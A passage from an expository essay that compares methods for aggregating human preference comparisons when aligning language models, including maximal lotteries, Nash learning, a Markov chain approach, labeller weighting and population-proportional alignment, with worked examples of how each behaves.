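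Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and that adding exact copies of a response does not distort the lottery. Near-copies can still change it, however close they are to the original.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend this rule for language models partly because it needs only pairwise comparisons. They define margins as differences in the number of voters, whereas Halpern and colleagues use differences in win rates. The two definitions give the same lottery when profiles are complete, but can give very different ones when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose 100 people compared *a* with *b* and 100 compared *c* with *a*, but only ten compared *b* with *c*, all with the same win rates as before. The differences in votes are 20, 20 and 4, so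 *a*'s probability falls from 50 per cent to 9 because fewer people compared *b* with *c*.

Missing comparisons cause a different problem. If nobody has compared poems *a* and *c* and the developer enters a margin of 0 for that pair, always choosing *a* is a maximal lottery, but so is choosing *a* two thirds of the time and *c* one third, even though *c* may have lost its only comparison.

Ties are easier to handle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that if people who are indifferent choose at random, forced choices lead to the same lottery as reported ties. The random choices add equally to both sides, so they cancel out of the margin. They do, however, shrink Bradley-Terry scores.

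### Nash learning and its worst-case guarantee

A language model can't compute a lottery over every possible text, so Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to whole models. It uses a general preference model to look for the language model π that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here *P*(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Developers approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself, usually with the same kind of penalty as in RLHF. For one prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. The preference model predicts every comparison missing from the profile, so the result depends on how well that model generalises to pairs people weren't asked about.

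Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the self-play method on small language models asked to name a favourite colour. In their simulated population, three in five people ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the rest ranked red first, green second and blue third. RLHF chose red almost every time, as Borda would, while self-play chose blue, the majority's favourite. When the rankings of three equal groups formed a Condorcet paradox, self-play chose each colour about a third of the time and RLHF settled on green. These results confirm the theory, but the simulated labellers all had complete rankings and supplied 2,048 comparisons of just three colours, so the results are little guide to sparse data or cyclic individual preferences.

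Gölz and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, give a different argument for Nash learning. They assume that each person has a reward between 0 and 1 for every response and answers comparisons by a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness η. A rule's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the rule delivers, in the worst case that fits the observed win rates. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the best achievable average reward.

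Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one poem to another, so distortion can be large. Suppose η is 50, and 60 per cent of people give *a* a reward of 0.1 and *b* a reward of 0. The other 40 per cent give *a* a reward of 0 and *b* a reward of 1. Poem *a* wins about 60 per cent of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.06, less than a sixth of the 0.4 for *b*. At a higher η, people reliably choose the poem they prefer even when the preference is weaker, so the loss from choosing the more frequent winner can be larger.

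For large η, Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery's distortion is at most about η/2, and that no rule can guarantee less if each person contributes one anonymous comparison. The worst-case distortion of RLHF without its penalty is at least about η, and the only upper bound they prove is a multiple of η². Nash learning's worst-case distortion is therefore at most about half that of RLHF without the penalty. This advantage is substantial, but it doesn't show that people would usually be happier with the result. The bounds also assume that each individual's preferences come from rewards, so they don't cover a labeller whose own preferences form a settled cycle.

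### The Markov chain alternative

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that preparing for the strongest opponent is too pessimistic. Their method starts from a current response *x* and draws a replacement *y* with probability

$$P(x \to y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{U(x,y)},$$

where μ(*y*) is the original model's chance of producing *y*, and *U*(*x*, *y*) is larger the more people prefer *y* to *x*. Repeating this step forms a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current state. The chain settles into a fixed distribution over responses, which is the method's answer.

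If the preferences fit a single score exactly, the chain reaches the RLHF solution in one step. Koriyama and Liang prove that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, and that their guarantee is stronger when the preferences are closer to fitting a score. When the cyclic part is small, the chain and Nash learning give nearly the same result, and the chain makes most of its correction to RLHF by the second step.

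Choosing each new answer as the one that most people prefer to the last can get users to their favourite sooner than Nash learning does. With three annotators in a Condorcet paradox, Nash learning gives each response a third of the time, so someone who keeps asking for new answers waits three draws on average for their favourite. Choosing by majority preference lowers the average to two.

When preferences are strong and cyclic, the two methods can differ greatly. Suppose *a* beats each of *b*, *c* and *d* with 55 per cent, and those three form a cycle with majorities of two thirds. If the original model produces all four equally often and *U* is 20 times the margin, the chain ends up producing *a* only 3 per cent of the time, because each member of the cycle beats the previous one by a larger majority than *a* does. Nash learning with the same *U* and a matching penalty produces *a* 71 per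 cent of the time, and without the penalty it always produces *a*. A developer who thinks that a Condorcet winner should win has good reason to avoid the chain here.

### Whose comparisons count, and how much?

All these methods start from margins or win rates, which already depend on the developer's decision about how much each person counts. Pooling gives every comparison the same weight. Suppose two labellers supply 80 answers each on very similar prompts and always prefer rhyming poems, while eight labellers supply ten each and always prefer free verse. Eight of the ten labellers prefer free verse, but it wins only a third of the comparisons.

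Weighting every comparison equally uses the data most efficiently if all labellers are judging the same thing and err equally often. If their tastes differ, it gives the most influence to the labellers who submit the most comparisons. The task format also affects influence, since a labeller who ranks several responses contributes many more comparisons than one who sees a single pair.

Dividing each labeller's weight by their number of answers gives everybody the same total influence, and free verse then gets 80 per cent. However, if the 240 answers are independent and equally noisy, the weighted result is only as precise as about 121 equally weighted answers. Labellers' influence on a single prompt can also still differ. Someone who answered only the goldfish question puts their whole weight on it, while someone who answered 100 questions puts a hundredth of theirs on it. Averaging by labeller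 within each pair avoids this, but it changes nothing when each person sees a pair only once, and prolific labellers still dominate a reward model that generalises across prompts.

A third option is to weight groups by their share of the population. If 5 of 100 labellers come from a group that makes up 20 per cent of the population, each of them counts four times and each of the others counts 0.84 times. Five people then represent a fifth of the population, so one careless labeller among them distorts the result a lot. The developer also has to decide which groups matter. Averaging within a group still hides disagreement among its members, as averaging over the whole pool did.

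Even with correct weights, a method that follows majorities may never produce the responses that minorities prefer. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer *a* to *b*, unpenalised RLHF and Nash learning both produce *a* every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes population-proportional alignment, in which a response's probability should roughly match the share of people who rank it first.

Win rates only set upper limits on those shares. Everyone who ranks *a* first prefers it to each rival, so their share can't exceed *a*'s lowest win rate, *u*(*a*). The method makes each response's probability proportional to its limit. If six labellers rank the responses *abc* and four rank them *bca*, the limits for *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which match the true shares. The next table applies several rules to the cycle from the lottery example, where *a* beats *b* with 60 per cent, *b* beats *c*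 with 70 per cent and *c* beats *a* with 60 per cent.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores, always taking the top one | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Heitzig's rule, with pooled win rates | acceptable | acceptable | excluded |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Markov chain, as preferences become very strong | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Population-proportional | 36% | 36% | 27% |

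Proportionality conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner. If 51 per cent rank *a* first, *a* is the Condorcet winner, and always choosing it leaves the other 49 per cent with nothing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore adds a setting that moves its method gradually towards the Condorcet winner. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the fully proportional version gave every film at least 49 per cent of its share of first choices, while RLHF and Nash learning left some films with nothing. But people preferred the proportional version's picks to a random film only 60 per cent of the time, against 77 to 78 per cent for the other two. The method also greatly reduced what a group could gain by misreporting its preferences.

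Only first choices count towards proportionality, so a response that 5 per cent of people rank first and everybody else finds offensive could appear about one time in twenty. For a question about income tax, it would make no sense to show each wrong answer in proportion to its support.

The method also depends on everyone having a complete ranking. In that case the limits add up to at least 1, because the shares of first choices add up to 1 and no limit is below the share it bounds. In the example with three labellers and four responses, the limits are 1/2, 1/3, 0 and 0, which add up to only 5/6, so they can't all be valid limits on the shares of first choices. If every labeller has the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a*, each poem loses all its comparisons with one rival, so all three limits are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero.
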